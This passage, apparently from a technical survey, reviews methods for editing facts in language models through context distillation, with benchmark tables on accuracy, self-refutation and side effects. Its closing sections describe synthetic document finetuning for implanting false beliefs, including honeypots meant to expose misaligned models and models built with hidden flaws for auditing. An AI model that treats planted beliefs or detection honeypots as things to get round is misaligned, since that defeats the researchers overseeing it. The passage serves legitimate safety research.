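Li and colleagues, who use explanatory news stories as premises, call their full method CODE (Causal On-policy Distillation for Editing). It trains the model in two stages using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning that the teacher writes in advance. For a single-step question such as "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", the teacher reads the story and writes several candidate reasoning traces $z_1, \ldots, z_K$. A program then scores each trace by how probable it makes the new answer $o'$ for the original model without the story:

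$$r(z_i) = \frac{1}{|o'|}\sum_{j=1}^{|o'|}\log p_0\big(o'_j \mid x, z_i, o'_{<j}\big)$$

Dividing by the answer's token count keeps long answers from scoring worse just because of their length. The student trains on the highest-scoring trace, followed by the answer.

The score favours traces that make sense on their own. A trace that describes the agreement to move the tower should make "Rome" likely even for a reader who hasn't seen the story, while a phrase like "as the article explains" would not. But a trace that only states that the tower is now in Rome could also score very well, so the score measures how strongly a trace points to the answer rather than how good its reasoning is.

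The second stage uses the on-policy loop with the forward divergence and a frozen teacher that reads the story. For each training example, the student writes nine answers of up to 180 tokens. To save memory, the program compares the two models' predictions only on tokens that are among the 24 most probable for either model. A single edit takes 20 training steps.

Li and colleagues tested two versions of CODE. The plain version trains only on single-step questions, so the multi-step questions in MQuAKE test whether the new fact propagates. The augmented version adds training data to match CaKE, a rival editor that trains on generated multi-step examples. The table shows results on false facts for questions with two, three and four steps.

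| Model | Method | Multi-step accuracy (2 / 3 / 4 steps) | Self-refutation rate (2 / 3 / 4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 10.3 / 9.0 / 3.5 | 24.2 / 25.9 / 40.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CODE, plain | 67.0 / 59.0 / 61.0 | 6.5 / 11.9 / 8.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CaKE | 69.3 / 61.0 / 72.5 | 14.3 / 15.0 / 13.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CODE, augmented | 79.3 / 68.5 / 78.0 | 3.2 / 2.4 / 5.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MEMIT | 31.3 / 18.0 / 18.5 | 29.4 / 26.6 / 33.5 |
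| Qwen-2.5-7B | CODE, plain | 75.3 / 71.0 / 75.5 | 5.8 / 5.7 / 4.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CaKE | 87.8 / 80.5 / 87.5 | 28.6 / 45.1 / 32.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CODE, augmented | 77.3 / 74.5 / 83.5 | 2.2 / 1.8 / 3.6 |

Plain CODE did far better than every competing method that trained without multi-step data, the best of which reached 35.0%. The paper's headline figures, 1.8% self-refutation and up to 83.5% accuracy, both come from the augmented version on Qwen, but they were measured on different groups of questions. Plain CODE's best figures are 4.4% self-refutation and 75.5% accuracy.

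CaKE was more accurate than augmented CODE on Qwen at every number of steps, by 4 to 10.5 points, but it contradicted itself far more often. The two measures can diverge this much partly because Li and colleagues count a multi-step question as correct if the model gets any one of three phrasings right, but count an edit as self-refuting if any one answer denies the new fact. The self-refutation tests also cover only single edited facts, so the 1.8% measures how often the model contradicts itself about the individual facts that the three-step questions rely on, not how often it does so during three-step reasoning.

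On real changes, plain CODE reduced the self-refutation rate to 0.5% on both models. Its accuracy advantage was less consistent. On three-step questions with LLaMA, CODE reached 70.5% accuracy, while AdaLoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights, reached 79.5% but had a self-refutation rate of 17.2%.

Li and colleagues also trained students with each stage removed and tested them on two-step questions about false facts.

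| Training | LLaMA accuracy | LLaMA self-refutation | Qwen accuracy | Qwen self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | – |
| Supervised stage only | 5.0 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| On-policy stage only | 12.0 | 0.9 | 31.0 | 45.4 |
| Both | 67.0 | 6.5 | 75.3 | 5.8 |

A low self-refutation rate means little unless accuracy is also high. The lowest rate in the table, 0.9%, comes from a student that got only 12.0% of the questions right. The rate excludes failed edits, and few of this student's edits succeeded. It got 10.9% of the intermediate facts right, down from 20.3% before training. On Qwen, the same shortened training gave a self-refutation rate of 45.4%.

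Neither stage achieved much alone. Li and colleagues argue that the supervised stage failed because of exposure bias, and that on-policy training alone failed because of the large initial gap between student and teacher. The second explanation seems reasonable, but the first is too strong, because the supervised stage was a brief preparation on selected traces and treated every token in them as the only correct one. The ablation doesn't include a student trained off-policy on the teacher's full probabilities.

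The off-policy students that Gao and colleagues trained on multi-step questions scored 83.0% on false facts when they wrote out their reasoning. The comparison is rough because their model was over four times larger and their training questions resembled the test. Still, the result suggests that off-policy distillation can also produce edits that persist when the model reasons, if the training questions are suitable.

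### When the student never reaches the new fact

A new fact can be so unfamiliar that the student's own answers never contain anything close to it. In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using passages about new facts and deliberately vague training prompts, such as "introduce X". If a passage describes Elvin Penner as a songwriter for Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran, an unedited model asked to introduce Penner may describe a different career. The teacher can then correct the first wrong word, but the rest of the answer is still about the wrong career, so the songs don't fit anywhere in it.

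The problem gets worse as the fact gets longer. If a fact takes five tokens and the student gives each correct token a 5% chance, it will write all five in a row about once in three million answers. The student can learn the first token from the teacher's probabilities even when it writes something else. But it reaches the later positions only after writing the earlier tokens, so at best it learns the fact piece by piece.

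Liu and colleagues let the teacher write some of the tokens. At each position, let $v^*$ be the teacher's most probable token. The teacher steps in if both of these hold:

$$\ln p_0(v^* \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \ln p_\theta(v^* \mid x, y_{<t}) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad p_0(v^* \mid c, x, y_{<t}) > \kappa$$

The first condition selects tokens the student is likely to miss, and the second requires the teacher to be confident. In the "Rome" example, the gap is $\ln 90$, or 4.5, and the teacher's confidence is 0.90. Where either condition fails, the student generates the token itself. On one dataset, the teacher supplied 26.8% of the tokens in the first round and 1.7% within three rounds, so training soon became almost entirely on-policy.

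The full method also includes ordinary fine-tuning on the passage. Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen-2.5-7B, using LoRA. They measured how often the model correctly answered questions about a single new fact, and how often it combined new facts in a multi-step question.

| Training | Single facts | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the passage | 73.3 | 32.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 65.4 | 33.3 |
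| On-policy distillation and fine-tuning | 81.7 | 51.3 |
| Teacher steps in | 82.1 | 52.0 |
| Teacher steps in, and fine-tuning | 83.2 | 54.7 |

Pure on-policy distillation did worse than plain fine-tuning on single facts and about the same on combined ones. Letting the teacher supply some of the text fixed most of this, but so did adding plain fine-tuning to the on-policy loss, which is much simpler. Using both added only about 3 points on combined facts, so on-policy training probably needs some source of the missing text rather than this particular rule for supplying it.

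In one test, edits made Louis XV a Christian Scientist and Ibn Saud the founder of Christian Science, and the models were asked who founded Louis XV's religion. The model fine-tuned with LoRA correctly named Christian Science but invented a Parisian mystic as its founder. The model trained with the full method named Ibn Saud. Fine-tuned models also tended to recite the whole passage when asked for one detail. For example, they did this when asked which singers Penner wrote for, while the model trained with the full method gave only the names.

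The gains depend on which weights the editor can change. Averaged over four models, the full method improved LoRA by 9.9 points on combined facts but improved fine-tuning of a single part of one layer by only 2.3. With this narrower training, Qwen-2.5 still answered 8.7% of the combined questions correctly.

CODE addresses the same difficulty with its supervised first stage, and *In-Context Editing* does so by putting the correct answer into the training text. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about recent disasters without any such help. Their training questions asked for particular details of named events, so even a wrong answer had a place near the start where the new information belonged. Specific questions may reduce the need for such help, though no experiment cited here varies the questions while keeping the method the same.

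### What the teacher should see

For the test on disasters, Shenfeld and colleagues collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on 2025 events that were not in Qwen-2.5-7B's training data. GPT-5 then wrote questions with answers. For each question, the teacher received both the article and the worked answer, while the student received only the question.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
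|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles' text | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| On-policy distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Right article in the prompt, no training | 91 | 100 |

The indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, depended on the new knowledge but didn't name the event. The 98% result is impressive because the model had to recall facts from several articles with no hint about which ones.

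When the teacher read only the article, however, the student got 75% fully correct, compared with 89% when the teacher also saw a worked answer and 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. The student did worse still when the teacher saw only the answer. On this measure, on-policy training therefore beat fine-tuning only when the teacher had both the article and the answer.

For an edit, a premise that states the new fact may not be the best context for every training question. An editor could first have the prompted model answer each question, check the answers, and then add each one to the premise in the teacher's prompt for that question. Checking matters more here than in off-policy training, because a wrong worked answer would distort the teacher's predictions on every answer the student writes to that question. This procedure extrapolates from the disaster experiment, where the facts didn't contradict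 anything the model had already learned.

Giving the teacher more context doesn't always help. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics with five kinds of teacher context. Two were a full worked solution and the final answer alone. The other three were short hints that left out the answer: a named method, a way of looking at the problem, or the problem's category. The table gives average scores on three competitions, using each model's best checkpoint for each one.

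| Teacher's context | Average length of hint (tokens) | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named method | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Way of looking at the problem | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer | – | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

For the two larger models, a short hint worked at least as well as a solution many times longer. Tian and colleagues suggest that a full solution may tie the teacher to one derivation, even when the student has started on another. The differences are small, though, and each trained score in the table comes from a single run. They also trained with three random seeds for the full solution and for two hints, the way of looking at the problem and the category. By the measure in the table, both hints still beat the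 full solution on average at 4B and 8B, but always by less than 1 point. The smallest advantage was 0.25 points, with a standard deviation of 0.65, for the way of looking at the problem at 8B.

This finding can't transfer directly to facts. A category is a useful hint in mathematics because the model can work out the rest, but no model can work out from "this is about the location of a landmark" that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The teacher's context has to include any information the student lacks. The finding could still apply to the reasoning that follows from the new fact. If a model can already name the river nearest a given city, a worked derivation may add nothing, or may make the teacher less helpful when the student reasons in a different way.

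Tian and colleagues also measured how far each context moved the teacher from the original model. The full solution moved it furthest at every model size but produced the best student only at the smallest. Someone editing a model therefore has to compare the students that different premises produce, rather than choose the premise that changes the teacher's probabilities most.

### When the extra cost is worth paying

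Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that on-policy distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Off-policy distillation avoids much of this extra work because the editor can compute the teacher's probabilities once and store them. In on-policy training, the student keeps writing new answers, and the teacher has to score each one. Reusing old answers would reduce the computation, but Song and Zheng point out that those answers come from an earlier version of the student and gradually stop showing the current student's mistakes.

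With CODE, Li and colleagues took 569 seconds to train one edit into Qwen-2.5-7B on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Training on 90 edits together took 55 seconds per edit, or just under an hour and a half in total, because each edit needed fewer steps. These times exclude writing and checking the stories. At every batch size, CODE's multi-step accuracy was 10 to 25 points higher than that of the other editors, though only on real changes, many of which the models already knew. General knowledge scores fell by about 0.3 points after the 90 edits.

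The cleanest evidence that on-policy training is worth the extra computation comes from choosing software tools, which isn't an editing task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained two students off-policy from the same teacher, one by fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and the other by matching the teacher's probabilities on those answers. Both did worse than the student trained on-policy. No experiment cited here compares on-policy and off-policy training on a fact that contradicts the model's old knowledge while keeping the premise, questions and computing time the same.

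Model size also affects the decision. On chemistry questions, the on-policy method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the worse result to the smallest model's weak use of its context, which makes it a poor teacher.

Models that reason at length before answering have more to gain from on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one such model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions with answers but no reasoning. Fine-tuning shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. On-policy distillation shortened them only to about 4,200 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. A long response also gives an edited model more opportunities to return to its old belief, and on-policy training can correct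 the model at those points.

For short answers about new facts that contradict nothing the model has learned, off-policy distillation on many questions is probably enough. With this method, Kujanpää and colleagues came close to the accuracy of looking up the documents. On-policy training is more worthwhile when an edit contradicts something the model has learned well and the model will write or reason at length. Even then, off-policy training should come first, because the student's own answers become useful training text only once it has partly learned the new fact. If its long answers are already consistent with the new fact, even when the prompt suggests the old one, the on-policy stage has little left to correct.

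## Side effects, repeated edits and many edits at once

An edit can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still fail if it also changes where the model says the Louvre is or makes the model worse at arithmetic. Context distillation causes some of this damage, though usually less than ordinary training on a text.

### Why matching probabilities changes less

Suppose an article about the tower's move contains the sentence "The ceremony began with a short speech". After "began with a", the model might give "short" a probability of 0.05, with or without the premise in its prompt. Ordinary training on the article treats "short" as the only right answer, so the gradient on that token is 0.05 − 1, or −0.95. This is larger in magnitude than the −0.89 on "Rome" in the earlier worked example, and it teaches the model the article's wording rather than the fact that the tower moved. In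 distillation, the teacher and the student both give "short" a probability of 0.05, so the gradient is zero.

*KLOD* (2026) suggests that preserving a model's other output probabilities helps even without a teacher that reads a premise. Its editor fine-tunes the model on the new answer while holding the rest of the output distribution in place. Across 3,000 consecutive edits, this greatly reduced the loss of locality, and ablations link the gain to the preserved probabilities rather than to a weaker edit. In some settings, though, the edits generalized less well to rephrased questions.

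### Two sources of damage

Let $p$ be the student, $p_0$ the original model, $c$ the premise and $x$ an unrelated question. By the triangle inequality for total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, c),\, p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p_0(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The first term on the right is how much the premise shifts the teacher's answer to a question it shouldn't affect. The second is how far the student's answer is from the teacher's, which can grow on any question outside the transfer set because the same weights produce all the student's answers. Both effects probably contributed to Snell and colleagues' weak scores on neighbouring facts.

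In an ablation, Padmanabhan and colleagues distilled a definition into GPT-Neo using sentences about other entities, and perplexity on unrelated text rose from 26.1 to 26.6. When they put the defined entity's name in front of the same sentences, perplexity fell to 25.7 instead. Without the name, the student had apparently learned to apply the definition to text about other things. The effect is small, but there were much bigger ones in an experiment with 10,000 edits.

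### Giving the teacher the premise only when it applies

In *DistillMIKE*, Qiao, Liu and Na (2024) withheld the premise from the teacher whenever a question didn't concern it. Their program stores all the edits in a list and searches it for the subject of each question. If the list has an edit about that subject, the teacher reads the edit and 12 worked examples before answering. If several edits share the subject, the program first looks for one with the same relation, then for the one closest in meaning. If none matches, the unedited model answers with no premise. The student learns from both kinds of answers through a small set of added weights.

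Qiao and colleagues first inserted the same 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J with MEMIT, then started the student from that edited model and distilled. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer.

| Model | Edited question | Paraphrase | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 14.7 | 15.1 | 84.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 88.1 | 38.7 |
| MEMIT (student before distillation) | 99.1 | 88.3 | 73.6 |
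| Teacher, premise on every question | 100 | 99.8 | 10.0 |
| Teacher, premise only where it applies | 99.5 | 99.0 | 77.8 |
| Student, related questions only | 99.3 | 98.5 | 72.9 |
| Student, related and unrelated questions | 97.1 | 95.4 | 78.6 |

A teacher that always had the premise got only 10% of the neighbours right. This is an extreme case, because all of its worked examples showed edits that applied and none showed a fact that should stay the same. Still, adding unrelated questions to the transfer set isn't enough if the teacher has the premise when it answers them, because the student then learns the teacher's mistakes more thoroughly. The teacher should answer these questions as the unedited model, as Kujanpää and colleagues had it do for their general instructions.

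The experiment also measured the damage done through shared weights. When Qiao and colleagues distilled unedited GPT-J on related questions alone, its score on neighbours fell from 84.0% to 51.5%, although the training included no questions about neighbours. When the same training started from the MEMIT model, the score fell by less than a point, probably because that model already gave most of the new answers, so there was less to learn. Adding unrelated questions then raised the neighbour score by 5.7 points but lowered the score on the edits by 2 to 3 points.

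It is unclear how well distillation could handle 10,000 edits without MEMIT, since no reported run combines an unedited student with unrelated questions. The paraphrase score is also inflated, because the student trained on the same paraphrases used in the test. The result on neighbours is more convincing because the student trained on only two of the ten that CounterFact supplies for each edit, though neighbours of the same edit tend to be similar.

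Deciding when the premise applies again requires sorting questions by topic, which is difficult. For "How far is the Louvre from the Eiffel Tower?", a program that takes the Louvre as the subject would find no edit, and the student would learn to keep the old distance. CounterFact's simple questions rarely expose this mistake. An editor could leave doubtful questions out of the unrelated set, or give the teacher the premise for them and read its answers.

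Unrelated training data can protect general abilities too. When Snell and colleagues taught TK-Instruct to add without written steps, they mixed 65,536 ordinary instruction examples with 10,000 distillation examples. Accuracy on eight-digit addition rose from 1% to 17%, while the score on other instructions went from 57 to 58. They didn't report a run without the ordinary examples, so it's unclear how many the model needed.

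The choice of related questions also matters. Gao and colleagues' distilled students kept 83.3% of neighbouring facts when trained on multi-step questions and 61.2% when trained on direct ones. In the same test, fine-tuning on direct questions kept 52.7% and MEMIT kept 75.4%. Changing the questions therefore helped more than replacing the fine-tuning loss with distillation.

### From 150 entities to thousands of documents

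To add many new entities at once, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained on the continuations for all of them in shuffled order. For each continuation, the teacher's prompt included the definition of the corresponding entity. They tried between 10 and 150 entities, with three random orders for each number of entities. Distillation worked across this range, while MEMIT made predictions about the entities worse once there were more than 25.

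The paper's abstract says the method doesn't harm performance elsewhere, even when it adds 150 entities. That was true for GPT2-XL, but GPT-Neo's predictions about unrelated entities got worse. The transfer set contained no text meant to keep those predictions from changing. The paper leaves open whether the method could add thousands of entities.

A later method works on whole documents and needs no generated text at all. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, call it DiSC, for Distillation via Split Contexts. It processes each document as follows:

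1. A program picks five sentences, always including the last and never the first.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads each chosen sentence after everything that precedes it in the document.
3. The student reads the chosen sentence alone.
4. Training lowers the KL divergence between their predictions over that sentence.

The earlier sentences are thus the premise, and the chosen sentence is the transfer text. The program joins all five sentences into a single input for the student and blocks attention between them, so one pass through each model covers them all. A possible weakness is that a sentence such as "He resigned in May" is as ambiguous to the student as the earlier question about an unnamed footballer.

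The researchers tested four models that already had the extra training, called post-training, that makes a model follow instructions and solve problems. One corpus had 5,000 invented news passages that changed known facts, and the other had 3,226 biomedical documents. They measured new knowledge with multiple-choice questions and old abilities with seven standard tests. These are the results on the news passages for two of the models, at the learning rate that taught each the most:

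| Model | Training | Changed facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | DiSC | 47.6 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 20.1 | 85.3 | 20.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 35.1 | 68.1 | 14.7 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DiSC | 49.5 | 75.1 | 17.9 | 64.6 |

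DiSC taught both models more and damaged them less. But Llama still lost 10 points in following instructions, which is serious, and both models got fewer than half of the changed facts right on questions with four options.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal also compared the methods at gentler settings, accepting a loss of about 5 points on each of the three abilities in the table. Across the four models, DiSC scored between 37.4% and 44.9% on changed facts, and fine-tuning scored between 32.6% and 38.5%. Fine-tuning preserved the old abilities about as well as DiSC did at these settings, so the advantage of DiSC is that it teaches the model more for a similar loss of old abilities.

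On the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-3B, fine-tuning with LoRA did better than DiSC, reaching 45.0% against 42.3% while losing less than 5 points on each of the three abilities. The comparison at gentler settings did not include LoRA.

Fine-tuning most harmed the abilities that post-training had improved most. Across the seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was at least 0.83 on three models and 0.56 on the fourth. This suggests that training on raw text pulls a model back towards its state before post-training, when it had mainly learned to continue documents. A penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities didn't reliably prevent this. On Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning with the penalty still cut the mathematics score to 27.6%. Distillation may do better because it removes the training target that causes this pull.

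Even so, a small change on the training text doesn't guarantee a small change elsewhere. In an earlier study of a simple network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence from the original model on the training data best predicted forgetting. With language models, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal found that this divergence correlated positively with forgetting for the news passages, but negatively in three of four comparisons for the biomedical documents. Each comparison had only six data points, so the question is open. The seven tests also don't measure locality in the narrower sense, since a model could keep all its mathematical ability and still wrongly place the Louvre in Rome.

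### Replacing one edit with another

A fact may change twice, so a later edit must be able to overwrite an earlier one. Snell and colleagues tested this on the numbered tasks described earlier by shuffling the numbers and training the student again. The student followed the number only if training paired each number with inputs from different tasks. Its accuracy on a task when given the wrong number was then 16%, compared with 61% when each number had appeared only with inputs from its own task.

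The mixture works because it removes every clue except the number. A student that recognises its task from the text has almost nothing to learn after a shuffle, since its answers already match the teacher's. In the mixed version, the same film review appears with all four numbers and needs a different response each time. As with ambiguous questions about documents, the loss of a student that ignores the number $n$ can't fall below the mutual information

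$$I(n; a \mid x)$$

where $a$ is the answer and $x$ the input. With separate inputs, this quantity is zero.

The failure is plainer in the results for single tasks. In choosing a plausible continuation, the student trained on separate inputs scored 77% with the right number and 85% with the wrong one, while the mixed student scored 76% and 18%. Averaged over the four tasks, mixed training did about as well after the shuffle as before it, so the old assignment had little lasting effect. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reassignment of four instructions and no facts.

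A second edit that moves the tower from Rome to Madrid needs a similar mixture, with questions of the same form about several landmarks, so that the student's answer depends on which landmark is named. The new questions must also cover the consequences of the old edit. If they ask only for the city, the student may answer "Madrid" and still name the Tiber as the nearest river.

When two contradictory edits are in the same batch, neither overwrites the other. If one teacher gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and another gives "Madrid" 0.90 for the same question, a student trained equally on both does best by giving each about 0.45, so its answer would vary between conversations. Qiao and colleagues avoided this by removing records that gave different answers for the same subject and relation, which reduced CounterFact from 21,919 records to 20,877.

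A filter like that misses indirect contradictions, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France". Putting related premises in one teacher prompt would at least show the editor how the teacher reconciles them, but no experiment cited here tests this.

### Long sequences of edits

In practice, edits often arrive one at a time. According to *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), tests of single edits are a poor guide to the effects of successive edits, because small unwanted changes add up and later edits interfere with earlier ones. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), leading locate-and-edit methods deteriorated over 10,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B but still worked when the same number of edits was made in a single batch.

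The experiments cited here test distillation on much shorter sequences of edits than some other methods have handled. *In-Context Editing* reports that its method did better than ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning over a sequence of up to 1,200 edits on Llama-2-7B-chat. Gao and colleagues trained on five successive batches and found a modest drop in accuracy on the earlier ones. Among other kinds of editor, *EtCon* (2025), which combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, stayed stable over 3,000 edits, while a fine-tuning baseline fell from 16.6% to nearly zero. *MEMOIR* (2025), which stores edits in an added memory module, reached 15,000 edits.

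The choice of teacher also matters when edits are made in sequence. If the original model answers the unrelated questions for the second edit, and one of them asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the student relearns "Paris" and loses the first edit. Snell and colleagues describe a variant by Choi and colleagues in which each student becomes the next teacher. This would preserve the first edit, along with any accidental damage.

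An editor who has kept the premises can avoid editing in sequence by going back to the original model and distilling all the current premises together, leaving out any that are outdated. The drawback is the computing time. Li and colleagues needed 55 seconds per edit in batches of 90. If that rate held, training 10,000 edits would take more than six days on one consumer graphics card.

### The cost compared with a longer prompt

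Keeping a fact in the prompt requires no setup but adds computation to every question. In Qiao and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the unedited model took 0.126 seconds per question and the distilled student took 0.132. IKE, which puts worked examples in every prompt, took 1.623 seconds, and the teacher, which used them only for related questions, averaged 0.360.

If training an edit takes $T$ seconds and saves $s$ seconds per question, it saves time overall after $T/s$ questions. With a training time of 55 seconds, that is about 37 questions compared with IKE and about 240 compared with the selective teacher. These figures combine different models and graphics cards, so they show only the rough scale, and they leave out the time to write the premise and check the answers. A premise of one short sentence adds far less to each question than a dozen examples do, so training an edit to replace it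 might take thousands of questions to save time.

Distillation is slow compared with other ways of changing the weights. *KLOD* takes 0.37 to 0.62 seconds per edit, about a hundredth of the time Li and colleagues report. A fact placed in the prompt instead is easy to remove and can't damage the weights.

A prompt can't hold thousands of facts, so a program has to find the right one for each question. A lookup by subject works for "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" but not for "Which iron tower could I visit on a weekend in Rome?", which doesn't name the tower. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can answer without a lookup, so the edit may be worth making even if few people ask such questions.

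## Whether the edited model believes the new fact

An edited model may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome on every test question but drop the claim when a user asks, "Are you sure?" Researchers therefore also check whether the model uses the new fact in other tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents facts from its original training. They say that a model that does all three believes the claim, without settling whether this is belief in the human sense.

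### Conversations that bring back the old fact

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, used MEMIT to put false facts into Llama-2-7B-chat and studied 50 edits that had passed the usual tests. GPT-4 then played a user who approached each fact through related topics without revealing the new answer. In 38% of the conversations the model went back to the old answer, and in 22% it came to reject both the old and new answers. One edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a Stephen King novel. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist, the model began to contradict itself about the book. In 16% of the conversations the model claimed that someone or something real, such as the actress Ellie Kemper, was fictional.

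Ma and colleagues also compared six editors on CounterFact, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They put a Wikipedia passage about the subject, with the old answer removed, before the question, and in some tests replaced the subject's name in the question with a pronoun. In a separate test, the user cast doubt on the new fact. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer, in percent.

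| Editor | Question alone | After the passage | After the passage, with a pronoun | When the user raises doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| MEND | 55.6 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 55.7 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 81.2 | 39.6 | 24.2 |
| SERAC | 100.0 | 70.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 93.2 | 83.5 | 1.3 |

KN, a locate-and-edit method, hardly worked. IKE, which keeps the new fact in the prompt, held up best after the passages and worst under prompts that raised doubts, which made the model return to the old answer 49.3% of the time. This is a bad sign for context distillation, whose teacher is prompted in much the same way. But one of those prompts also suggested the old answer, so the model may just have deferred to the user. To tell whether it did, one would need to know how often it gives up true facts under the same pressure.

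*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the failures that occur when a passage comes before the question. Words related to the old fact attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention and lead it to give the old answer. The effect is stronger when the words come from the user than when the model wrote them. The paper's editing method, CoRE, puts such distracting text before the edited statement during editing and penalizes how much the model's hidden states vary between texts. Someone using distillation could likewise put distracting sentences before the training questions, if the teacher still gives the new answer when they are present.

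Standard scores miss most of this. CounterFact compares the probabilities of two answers directly after a short prompt, so a model can pass without generating any text. Li and colleagues call the result an "illusion of success". They let models edited with CaKE, AdaLoRA, MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit write freely, and measured self-refutation. AlphaEdit is a descendant of MEMIT that limits the weight change to directions that leave a large set of reference facts unchanged. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, self-refutation occurred in 4.1% to 29.3% of edits when the prompts were plain questions. When the prompts also offered both answers, the rate reached 47.3% for AdaLoRA and nearly 30% for AlphaEdit. They add that scoring answers by matching tokens overestimates success.

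### What belief depth measures

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests to address these worries. They define belief depth by three properties: how far a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks and reasoning (generality), whether the claim survives scrutiny and direct challenge (robustness), and whether the model represents the claim internally similarly to true statements.

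They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts fall into four groups by plausibility:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |
| Earlier events | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 (they rejected it) |
| Subtle falsehoods | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
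| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. This description can answer questions that the fact alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity followed a cube law.

Slocum and colleagues compared prompting, mechanistic editing and synthetic document finetuning. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective. For mechanistic editing, they split the description into single sentences and inserted them with AlphaEdit.

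### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning implants a claim by ordinary training on many generated documents that treat it as true. Wang and colleagues described it in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. The researchers write the description of the world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then lists ideas for each kind and writes the documents.
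3. The language model criticizes and revises each document. The revisions that help most are those that make it agree with the description and state the claim more directly.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document, leave the tag out of the loss, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They train the model to predict the next token of all this text, as in pretraining.

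The training data includes the tag and the web pages because a model trained on the documents alone brings up the new fact where it doesn't belong. A full run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 per fact to generate. Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated two uses. One was to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, which the model then gave out even when users had broken through its safety training. The other was to build honeypots, situations in which a misaligned model's false belief leads it to do something that researchers can detect. Others have used the method to build models with known hidden flaws, on which auditors can test their techniques, as Sutradhar and Roger (2026) recount in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*

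Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on text that assumes the claim, and whoever writes that text decides what the claim implies. Context distillation trains the model on its own prompted answers, so the implications come from the model itself. The synthetic documents also express no doubt about the claim, so training on them pushes the probability of the old answer towards zero, whereas a distilled student keeps whatever probability its teacher gives that answer. This might make a distilled belief shallower, though no experiment cited here compares the two methods.

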